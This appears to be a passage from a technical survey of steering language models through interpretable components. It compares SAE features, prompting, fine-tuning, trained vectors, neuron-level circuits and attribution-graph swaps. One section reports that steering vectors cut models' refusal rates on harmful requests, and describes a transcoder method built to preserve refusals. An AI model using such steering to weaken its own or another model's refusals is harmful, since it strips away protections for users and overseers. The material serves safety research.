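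Activations may be the wrong guide for a more basic reason. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compares ways of building a single direction for a concept chosen in advance, such as the difference between "he" and "she". Some methods average the model's activations, as difference-in-means does, while others average gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation or weight would affect the model's preference for one word over the other. Across 15 tasks and ten models, activations were best for detecting the concept and gradients were best for changing the model's behaviour.

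The timing of the two signals helps explain this. Before the model has chosen between "he" and "she", its activations are the same whichever word comes next. To get a difference in activations, the experimenter has to insert each word and read the activations there, after the choice. But an intervention has to act before the choice, where a gradient can already be calculated. The same problem affects SAE features selected by their activity on the word itself. When Drechsel and Herbold instead selected features by their activity just before the word, these were worse at detection and, in most models, better at intervention. They still did far worse than the gradient methods, which need no dictionary of features.

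## Comparisons with prompting, fine-tuning and other steering methods

An engineer who wants a model to write about baseball can prompt it to, fine-tune it on text about baseball, or steer it with a difference-in-means vector computed from a few dozen examples. Steering with an interpretable component is worthwhile if it works better than these methods, or about as well with fewer side effects. On the main benchmark comparing them, SAE features did worse than all three. Researchers have since got much better results from SAE features by using labelled data, but the other methods have improved too.

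### How AxBench works

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods of detecting and producing concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It took 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model from a public list of labels for SAE features. For every concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary responses. Most methods learned from these 144 examples.

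In the detection task, a method scores each passage by how strongly the concept is present. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it (0.5 is chance). Some passages are deliberately misleading because they use a related word in a different sense.

In the steering task, the model answers ten everyday instructions while an experimenter steers it towards the concept. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean described earlier:

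score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. Each steering method is tested at 14 strengths, with one set of instructions used to choose the best strength and another to score it. Prompting and fine-tuning have no strength to adjust, so they get one attempt. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the experimenter puts it before the user's request.

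| Method | Detection, average | Steering, Gemma-2-2B layer 20 | Steering, Gemma-2-9B layer 20 | Steering, average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | not tested | 0.714 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
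| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 |

LoReFT trains a small low-rank change to the model's activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely. Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts on the smaller model.

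The last two rows show the gap that Drechsel and Herbold also found between detecting a concept and producing it. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick the SAE feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

The choice of concepts both helps and hurts SAEs. Every concept on the list has a feature that is supposed to represent it, while a concept an engineer chooses might have none. But an automatic system wrote the labels, and Wu and colleagues think it favoured single words and missed more abstract meanings. A wrong label hurts only the SAE, because the other methods learn from examples written to fit the label. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to the labels. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained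 and not organised by subject, so average results across them are a poor guide to the kinds of control people want.

### How far the ranking applies to MLP layers

The SAEs in AxBench were all trained on the residual stream, and the benchmark didn't include MLP neurons, transcoder features or SNMF groups. Steering with any of these also adds a vector to the residual stream, so the warning about labels still applies, but the SAE scores don't because the vectors are different. Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF groups with difference-in-means, but they used an easier test and didn't include prompting or fine-tuning in the comparison.

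The prompting score is more useful here because it doesn't depend on which components an engineer would otherwise use for steering. An MLP method that scored twice as high as difference-in-means on AxBench would still score well below prompting.

### Better fine-tuning and better vectors

The original LoRA baseline was weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA on 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in the original benchmark. Each concept used the learning rate that worked best on the other 499. The new LoRA score is also well above the 0.731 for prompting on the same model, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

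Steering has also caught up with prompting, using vectors that imitate it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction changes a model's activations at each token of its answer. Some tokens changed a lot and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained an intervention that sets its own strength at each token:

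new activation = h + α × ReLU(w · h + b) × z

Here h is the residual stream, z is the steering vector, and α is the overall strength. Training adjusts w, b and z to make the steered activations resemble those of the prompted model. Applied at every layer, the method scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller model, the concept was more prominent than with prompting, but the answers were noticeably less relevant.

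One of their simpler versions adds a constant vector at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, exactly as difference-in-means does, but trains the vector to reproduce the prompted activations. It scored 0.903, against 0.322 for difference-in-means. A single vector at that layer can therefore steer quite well, and the low scores of the SAE features at the same layer are due to the particular vectors they supply. The same training worked much less well on Gemma-2-2B, where it scored only 0.311.

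### Choosing and labelling features with human tags

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to their own posts on 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, on subjects including cooking, law and sports.

For each feature and post, they calculated the share of tokens on which the feature is active. They then treated the feature as a detector that predicts a tag whenever this share exceeds a threshold τ, and scored the match with a version of the F1 score:

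F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w × FP + FN), using the best τ

TP counts the posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP counts the false alarms, and FN counts the misses. The weight w corrects for how common the tag is. For a tag on 1% of posts, their setting counts a false alarm about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

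Gemma-2-9B was steered by fixing a feature's activation at a high value on every token. With the "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French as "Bonsoir" and then warned against drinking too much, which scored 1.5. With the "China" feature, the model described Beijing when asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. This response scored zero because it ignored the instruction.

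On several forums, the average came close to the LoRA score from the original AxBench, about 0.6 on this model. SAE features had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 there. Prompting still did better. A similar attempt on Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of SAEs, did not steer the model well.

Supervision seems to account for most of the gain, though the reported results don't show exactly how much. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their original labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so the new test procedure did not cause the gain. Features selected using the tags steered better than random ones even with their original labels, so selection helped on its own. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, as did using less sparse SAEs.

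Part of the gain comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the tags than with the original labels, probably because "baseball" is easier to write about than a typical description of an SAE feature. Easier concepts can't explain the whole gain, since the gap between steering and prompting on the concept rating also mostly closed. But Jørgensen and Hansen compared their features with LoRA's published score on the original concepts, and LoRA would probably have scored higher on the tags too.

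Jørgensen and Hansen also select their concepts, keeping only the best matches among all features and tags, so a concept that no feature represents well drops out. In AxBench, the concept is given and the task is to find the best feature for it, and picking that feature with labelled data didn't help. Jørgensen and Hansen show that some SAE features do steer towards what their labels describe, which is encouraging for interpretability. This helps an engineer who already has a concept in mind only if that concept is among the matches. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and think it less useful in production than in research.

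### Steering a few units across many layers

Another way to make steering more precise is to change only a few of the model's own units. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found that changing 64 units spread over many layers can be enough to make a model perform a task. The paper calls these units neurons, but they are individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, so the results are not direct evidence about MLP neurons.

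The method, DSI, starts with two sets of prompts. One set gives ten solved examples of a task, such as translating English words into French, and the other gives none. For each unit, the researchers compute the average difference in activation between the two sets, a′. They multiply it by a gradient, which estimates how much a small increase in that unit would raise the correct answer's logit:

estimated effect = gradient × a′

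They select the units with the largest estimated effects. An optimiser then repeatedly adjusts which units to change and how strongly, while keeping the number of units fixed.

The repetition matters because the effects of separate changes don't simply add up. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x into two units and multiplies them, giving x². If x is 3, raising the input by 1 raises the output by 7, and raising one of the copies by 2 raises the output by 6. Doing both raises the output by 15, more than the sum of 13. In Llama-3.2-3B, some of the units with the largest estimated benefit lowered the correct answer's logit when the researchers changed them.

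They tested DSI on 12 tasks. In six, the model has to produce something that isn't in the prompt, such as a capital city, and in the other six it has to pick a word from the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy on each group when the prompt contains no examples.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, produce | Llama-3.2-3B, pick | Qwen-3-8B, produce | Qwen-3-8B, pick | Gemma-3-4B, produce | Gemma-3-4B, pick |
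|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Function vector, best layer | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.43 | not tested | not tested |
| 64 units, no repeated adjustment | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| DSI, 64 units | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of attention heads that matter across tasks. DSI beat it easily with fewer than 0.1% of the available units, and often matched a prompt with ten examples. But the comparison favours DSI, because its optimiser trains directly on correct answers for each task, while a function vector is built only from averages. A trained steering vector or a LoRA would have been a stronger baseline.

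Ernst and colleagues report that DSI did about as well on AxBench as recent steering methods when it changed as many units as the residual stream has dimensions, and that it kept most of this performance with 1,024 units. The chosen units were only partly specific to each concept. In the 256-unit sets for 150 concepts that steered well in Gemma-2-9B, 81 units appeared in more than 80% of the sets, so these units made up at least a quarter of the average set. The other units did carry some meaning, since concepts with overlapping sets tended to be related.

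DSI could in principle select MLP neurons in the same way, because it needs only activations and gradients. Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement with about a hundred MLP neurons, which suggests that this is worth trying.

### How steering one behaviour changes others

AxBench would catch a vector that makes a model ignore instructions, but not one that makes it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects systematically. They made difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and admitting uncertainty, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In each model, about 50 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. They applied each of these vectors to the residual stream at five strengths, and another language model scored the resulting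 texts from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs, or 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered, showed a side effect. A typical side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. A single trade-off between long, helpful answers and short ones accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects.

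Ong and colleagues found that steering vectors more similar to a direction representing refusal did not change refusal more, so the similarity check developers sometimes use to judge whether a vector is safe doesn't work. No symmetric measure of similarity between two directions could fully predict side effects, because these depend on which direction is used for steering. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

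Their own forecast follows the vector through the next few layers:

predicted effect on behaviour j = (W v) · rⱼ

The vector v is the one added to steer the model, and rⱼ is a direction that detects behaviour j a few layers later. W is a matrix, fitted to ordinary text, that approximates the layers in between. This resembles the direct-effect formula, with W approximating the later layers that the formula leaves out. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the direction of the effect right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. The best predictor of size was how easily a behaviour changes under steering in general.

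Steering can sharply reduce refusals. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors meant to make models comply more often with harmless requests cut Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 86% to 30% and Gemma-7B's from 90% to 68%.

### Training a replacement layer to preserve refusals

Supervised transcoder replacement (STR) is meant to prevent this damage by changing the layer that receives the steering. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder and trained the transcoder to preserve the model's refusals during steering. Unlike the patching recipe described earlier, this method discards the original layer's output entirely, including the part that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

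They wanted to strengthen corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They measured it with questions that have two possible answers, as the probability U that the model gives to the corrigible one. During training, they steered 256 of the transcoder's features with a temporary vector and minimised the sum of three losses:

- Target loss: −log U, with steering on. This rewards the transcoder if steering makes the model more corrigible.
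- Protection loss: the KL divergence from the original, unsteered model's predictions on harmful requests, with steering on. This penalises any change in how the model responds to them.
- Fidelity loss: the KL divergence from the original model on corrigibility questions, harmful requests and general text, with steering off.

They then froze the transcoder, discarded the temporary vector, and fitted ordinary steering methods to the new model. Two of these, a difference-in-means vector and a vector trained only to raise U, had no protection of their own. A third, OPIUM, also uses harmful requests to fit its vector.

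All the harmful requests used in training came from one dataset, SALAD-Bench. The table shows the results on 1,073 requests from three other datasets. "Harm" is the percentage of harmful requests that the model satisfied, according to a judge model, and "target" is the average of U as a percentage.

| Steering method and model | Gemma-3-4B, target | Gemma-3-4B, harm | Llama-3.1-8B, target | Llama-3.1-8B, harm | Gemma-3-12B, target | Gemma-3-12B, harm |
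|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, original | 77.11 | 11.44 | 76.71 | 17.16 | 73.15 | 10.92 |
| None, STR | 78.50 | 10.85 | 79.25 | 16.29 | 78.19 | 11.09 |
| Difference-in-means, original | 80.31 | 45.85 | 83.15 | 25.82 | 81.46 | 32.77 |
| Difference-in-means, STR | 79.53 | 14.49 | 82.23 | 14.41 | 84.13 | 12.29 |
| Trained vector, original | 79.74 | 42.46 | 74.10 | 20.37 | 82.02 | 34.97 |
| Trained vector, STR | 79.57 | 14.42 | 84.73 | 15.36 | 84.13 | 12.91 |
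| OPIUM, original | 80.66 | 38.85 | 80.75 | 17.41 | 81.35 | 26.33 |
| OPIUM, STR | 79.35 | 13.83 | 80.18 | 16.54 | 84.09 | 12.36 |

With the trained vector, STR cut compliance with harmful requests by about 66% on Gemma-3-4B and 63% on Gemma-3-12B, which left both models close to their unsteered rates. The target barely changed on the smaller model and rose by about two points on the larger one. The reductions in compliance held up on datasets that the transcoder was not trained on.

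The gains in corrigibility are more modest, and some of them don't come from steering. On Gemma-3-12B, the steered STR model scored 11 points higher on corrigibility than the original model, but 5 of those points came from training the new layer, before any steering. STR is therefore partly a weight edit, although the fidelity loss was supposed to prevent training from changing the model's behavior.

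### Whether the features or the protection data explain the benefit

Yu and colleagues motivate STR with polysemanticity, because a transcoder might separate corrigibility from refusal where the two share neurons. But their procedure doesn't require the features to be interpretable. They chose the 256 features by how differently the features respond to corrigible and incorrigible answers, then trained the whole transcoder further. Features that were interpretable at the start may not have stayed so.

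Using OPIUM on the original model indicates what the protection data can do without a transcoder. On Llama-3.1-8B, it kept harmful compliance at 17.41%, close to the unsteered 17.16%. It helped much less on the two Gemma models, leaving compliance at 38.85% and 26.33%. A replacement layer was far more effective on the Gemma models, even with vectors that had no protection of their own.

This still doesn't show that sparse features explain the difference. OPIUM can adjust only a single vector, which has 2,560 entries in Gemma-3-4B, while the transcoder has about 336 million weights that can adapt to the same kind of data. The transcoder also trains on the model's final predictions, whereas OPIUM compares activations at one layer. Any layer with that many adjustable weights might have learned to preserve refusals. Researchers could test this by training the original MLP layer, or a LoRA on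 it, with the same three losses, or by training a transcoder without the protection loss. Yu and colleagues reported neither test, so the protection data and the freedom to retrain a whole layer remain the simpler explanation.

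## Interventions guided by a map of the model's reasoning steps

A component's label may suggest what a model will write when someone turns the component up, but not which later components will respond. Some researchers therefore trace which components influence which on a given prompt, and use the resulting map to predict how changing one step will affect later ones. In the best-known results, researchers swap one step for another, so that a model that should be reasoning about Texas gives the answer for California. Across whole sets of questions, the success rate of such swaps has ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the task. More than one map can also be consistent with the same successful swap.

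### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. If ten layers in a row add to the same concept, each layer's transcoder needs a feature for it, and a map of the computation has to include all ten. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in 2025, avoids this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but has a separate decoder vector for that MLP layer's output and for the output of every later one. If z_ℓ is the list of feature activations at layer ℓ, the CLT approximates the output of MLP layer m as

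ŷ_m = D_1,m z_1 + D_2,m z_2 + … + D_m,m z_m

where D_ℓ,m contains the decoder vectors from layer ℓ to layer m. A feature's direct effect on a token is then the sum of its effects through all the layers it writes to.

Interventions are more complicated when a CLT feature writes to many layers. Changing layer 10's output alters what MLP layer 11 computes, and the feature may already include that response in what it writes to layer 11. If it does, an experimenter who adds the feature's vectors at both layers and also lets layer 11 respond will count the same effect twice. One way to avoid this is to hold the later MLP outputs at their original values plus whatever the feature writes to them.

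An attribution graph is a map of the computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens and the reconstruction errors, which are included because even a good cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is an imperfect copy. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, the largest CLT agreed with the original model's top token on 50% of prompts. Each connection is a direct effect, the amount that one node adds to the input of another. The software library *circuit-tracer* computes these effects for ordinary transcoders as well as CLTs. Other researchers have built graphs from neurons or from pieces of weight matrices.

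The graph is exact for the prompt it describes, given fixed attention patterns and normalisation, but it is less reliable for predicting the effects of interventions. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 3 units from a Texas feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and −4 from its bias, so its activation is 2. Removing the Texas feature lowers the input to −1, which ReLU turns into 0, so the activation falls by only 2 even though the graph correctly shows a contribution of 3.

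The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt. A graph for a question about Dallas will normally contain no California features, so its connections can't be used to predict what would happen if someone added them. That prediction has to come from the features' labels or from a second graph for a question about California. The basic graph also doesn't explain why the attention layers moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

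### Swapping steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models, on prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together led to "Austin", according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, DeepLearning.AI's account of the study.

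If this map is right, changing the state in the intermediate step should change the city in the answer. *Paper of the Day*, another summary of the study, reports that when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This result is more specific than making a model talk about California, because the model gave the one city that fits both the new state and the request for a capital, even though the question still mentioned Dallas.

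The researchers checked other maps in the same way, by predicting an answer and comparing it with the model's output. For "the opposite of small is", they replaced the antonym features with synonym features, and the model answered "little" instead of "large". A reviewer of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which describes these experiments, notes that the synonym swap needed about four times the usual activation. The swap needed the same strength in several languages, which the reviewer takes as evidence that the features are multilingual.

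In a test of rhyme, the researchers gave the model a first line that ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Hanna and Ameisen describe how the researchers found features for the rhyming word that were active before the model wrote it. Changing these features altered both the last word and the words leading up to it.

These experiments show that such swaps can work in a large commercial model. But they are individual examples, so they don't measure how often a swap will work on prompts that weren't hand-picked.

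### Tracing subject-verb agreement to neurons

Arora and colleagues built a map without a CLT, using the model's own MLP neurons. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they often treated a single entry in the MLP layer's output vector as a "neuron". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations aᵢ, from before the layer's output matrix combines them. One active neuron writes a whole vector vᵢ, which has 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, so a computation that one activation node can represent may need thousands of output nodes. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training for useful signals to align with individual neurons, but not with individual output entries.

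The researchers tested this on a benchmark where the model must choose the verb form that agrees with the subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, it should choose "have" over "has". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number. They used 300 pairs for each of four sentence types to choose the neurons, and 40 other pairs to test them.

To rank the neurons, they multiplied two numbers:

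score = (a − a′) × gradient

Here a is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and a′ is its activation on the partner. The gradient estimates how much the logit difference between the two verb forms would change per unit of activation. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between a′ and a. This takes several passes through the model, and the estimate can still be noisy.

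RelP, the rule that Arora and colleagues used, needs one pass. It computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that holds fixed the attention patterns, the sizes used in normalisation, and the factor between 0 and 1 by which Swish multiplies a neuron's gate reading. Only the gradient comes from this copy, and the final tests use the real model.

Gated neurons need a further correction. With the Swish factor s held fixed, a neuron's activation is s(g · x)(k · x). Multiplying the input x by the gradient counts this product twice, once for g · x and once for k · x, so the total attribution is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at this step. Otherwise, a path's score would double each time it passed through a gated MLP layer.

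Arora and colleagues then tested the highest-scoring neurons in two ways. If m is the logit difference in favour of the correct verb, both tests use the same scale:

(m after the intervention − m with every neuron ablated) / (m in the intact model − m with every neuron ablated)

Keeping only the chosen neurons and mean-ablating the rest should give a score near 1, called faithfulness. Ablating only the chosen neurons should give a score near 0, called completeness. For example, suppose m is 4 in the intact model and 0 with every neuron ablated. If m is 3.8 with only the chosen neurons and 0.2 without them, the scores are 0.95 and 0.05.

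In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, about 100 neurons were enough to control agreement. About 200, counting a neuron separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. Circuits built from entries of the output vector had to be about 100 times larger. With RelP, neurons did as well as SAE features from the MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include the reconstruction error. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons.

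Some of the neurons have clear roles. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 30 is active on singular nouns and on "it". But their automatic labels can be misleading. The label for one layer 19 neuron mentions the Portuguese word "podem", but the neuron's strongest examples suggest it detects plural subjects in English.

The connections are much harder to read than the list of neurons. Arora and colleagues had to select about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the behaviour. The test also covers only the difference between two verb forms, so it doesn't show what else the model loses without these neurons. Ablating the neurons removes the preference for the correct verb, which is easier than making the model prefer the wrong one.

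### The city-to-capital question in Llama

Arora and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They excluded 12 neurons that are active on almost every input, then kept the 257 that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 of these with meaningful labels and sorted them by hand into six groups, which matched the categories in Anthropic's graph for Claude.

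The researchers tested the groups by multiplying their activations by values from −4 to 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, when they suppressed the two neurons in the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. The six-neuron group labelled "state" never changed the top answer. Perhaps other components represent the idea of a state just as well, or perhaps the labels are wrong.

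This test is less demanding than Anthropic's swap because suppressing "Texas" only has to change the answer to some other capital, and dozens of cities would count as a success. The researchers also chose which strengths to show for each group.

They tested one neuron more systematically, a layer 23 neuron from the "say a capital" group, on all 50 questions in their dataset. By scaling it between zero and twice its normal activation, they could flip the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is impressive for a single neuron, though on the remaining questions other components must have been enough to keep the capital as the top answer.

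On 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose influence depends on the last digit of the answer, and found strong examples for all ten digits. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons could easily produce a few convincing false matches, so as a control they repeated the search for remainders after dividing by other numbers. They found strong examples only for 2 and 5, the two that divide 10 evenly.

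The other experiment, on antonyms in nine languages, found neurons for particular languages, for words such as "hot" and for attributes such as temperature. It found no single neuron for the idea of an opposite, so the swap from antonym to synonym has no obvious counterpart in Llama's neurons. The two studies used different models, so we can't tell whether the CLT found something that a neuron-level analysis misses or whether Claude works differently from Llama.

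### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

A map can lead to more than one prediction, and an intervention may confirm only some of them. For example, in their work on planning in the Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen require a feature that represents a planned word to have two effects. It should make the model write that word later, which they call forward planning, and choose earlier words that lead up to it, which they call backward planning.

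The "an accountant" experiment described earlier met both conditions. To avoid choosing features by hand, Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active just before the article and either promoted the planned noun or had that noun in at least five of its ten strongest examples. Ablating these features made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had originally got right. In cases they had got wrong, boosting these features helped more than boosting random features did. The features had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is the model's default and needs little support. A version of the task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was also less successful.

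When Hanna and Ameisen used these features to steer models in other contexts, the models often wrote the planned noun but seldom the matching article. A map made from one kind of sentence may therefore not predict what the same features will do in another.

To study longer plans, the researchers used rhyming couplets. They had the models continue 985 first lines, then looked for features that represent the sound of the rhyme at the end of the first line. To change the rhyme, they multiplied the activations of these features by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their original activation. They found both multipliers by manual search.

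With steering, the larger models ended the new line in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Even without steering, the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time. If near-rhymes that share only a vowel are included, the steered models succeeded up to 60% of the time.

The rhyme features affect the last word, but if the model were also planning backwards, steering them should have changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases. Steering had changed the middle of the line, but not in a way that made the new rhyme more likely. Someone who checked only the last word might have concluded that Qwen-3 plans whole lines, as Claude seems to.

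The researchers did find some planning over shorter distances. A few features promote a specific word, such as "night" in "in the night", before the model is ready to write it. When they steered ordinary stories with these features, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase leading up to the word. Only a small share of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context, and the results were sensitive to the steering strength.

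### Swaps across whole sets of questions

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a simpler map and tested many more swaps. They ran prompts through Gemma-2-2B and recorded the five strongest SAE features at each token in every layer. They dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, then linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. The linked features form groups that often correspond to one idea, such as China or capital cities. Correlation doesn't show that one feature causes another, so the researchers used ablation to find which groups affect the model's output.

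To change an answer, they ablated one group and amplified another. If they ablate the group for China and amplify the one for Nigeria, the model should answer a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They could also replace the relation, so that the model names China's language instead of its capital, or replace both the country and the relation. The table gives the average success rates.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
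|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing the form or meaning of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the verb task, switching the relation to "first letter" worked 81% of the time, but switching it to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked, a difference the averages don't show. Groups of features worked better than single features. On country facts, using only the most influential feature for each idea lowered the three success rates to 83%, 83% and 75%.

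Deng and colleagues also measured side effects by ablating groups from one task and testing the model on the others. The intact model answered every question correctly. Ablating the country groups left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Ablating the verb groups reduced accuracy much more, to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

These success rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the groups partly by looking at what the model wrote after each ablation, and for verbs they used whichever version of a group steered best. But they tested the swaps on questions worded differently from those used to find the groups, so the groups are not tied to one wording.

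### Ablations that left the answer unchanged

All those results come from SAEs on the residual stream. The method worked much less well when Deng and colleagues tried the translation task with MLP transcoders. For some prompts, they could ablate essentially all of the top transcoder features without changing the model's answer. They found groups that mattered for only seven of the 11 words. They then tried to switch the target language at every whole-number strength up to 20. The best strength, 13, worked 27% of the time, compared with 98% for the SAEs.

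They attribute this at least partly to the transcoder's error term, which stays in place when the features are ablated and may carry some of the information about the target language. Their SAE experiments did not have this problem because they replaced the residual stream at each layer with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the error. This gives the features more control, but the model being steered is then somewhat different from the original.

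The error term is a plausible explanation, but there are others. A transcoder covers only the MLP layers, so the attention layers can still carry information about the target language from the prompt to the answer. Weaker features outside the top five may also contribute, and later layers may compensate for the ablated features. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could ablate the features and also replace the error with its average over other prompts. If the answer then changed, the error had been carrying the information. Deng and colleagues did not report this test.

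An attribution graph may show every important feature and still omit enough of the computation for a behaviour to persist after an attempt to remove it. The size of the graph's error nodes gives some warning, but the nodes have no labels, so the graph doesn't show what they contain.

### Why different maps can predict the same swap

Suppose a model has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin and answers the question in one step. Its Texas features are active, but they contribute little to the answer. If an experimenter removes them and adds strong California features, the model may well answer "Sacramento" anyway, because a request for a capital and a strong signal for California both favour it. This successful swap would show that the model can get from a state to its capital, but not that it did so when it answered "Austin".

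Removing the Texas features without adding anything is a better way to tell the two maps apart. Austin should lose most of its lead over other capitals if the model reasons in two steps, but very little if it has memorised the answer. Arora and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" neurons in Llama, and the result supports two steps, though only for one question. Another option is to block a route, as Hanna and Ameisen did by freezing all other features. Their test rules out a map in which the accountant feature promotes "an" only directly. Boosting the feature without freezing the others would have given the same result under either map.

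The choice of strength also affects how much a swap can prove. Suppose Austin leads Sacramento by 6 logits. According to the map, removing Texas reduces the lead by 2, and adding California at its normal activation reduces it by another 2. If the effects scale in proportion, the answer should flip when California is at just over twice its normal strength. If it takes four times, the California features have only about half the effect the map predicts, or something outside the map is still supporting Austin. An experimenter who increases the strength until "Sacramento" appears will count both cases as successes. Predicting the strength in advance would be a stricter test, and it needs no new tools because the map already contains the numbers.

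Choosing prompts after seeing which ones give clear maps makes success look more common than it is. Mao and colleagues guarded against this in their study of how models store and recall facts about a user. They used 70% of their examples to identify the important transcoder features, then ablated the top ten on the remaining 30%, with random features from the same layers ablated for comparison. Ablating the features for storing facts changed the probability of the expected next token by 0.35 more than ablating random ones in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3, and by 0.70 more in the 4-billion-parameter model.

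The maps were good by that measure. But Mao and colleagues also set a larger group of storage and recall features to zero while the models did the whole task, which takes many tokens and several separate model calls. The 8-billion-parameter model's recall fell from 90% to 24%, as the map would suggest. Recall fell only from 84% to 79% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and it rose from 92% to 97% in the 14-billion-parameter model. So a map can correctly predict the next token but be wrong about whether the model will complete the task.

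## Rewriting single facts in MLP weights

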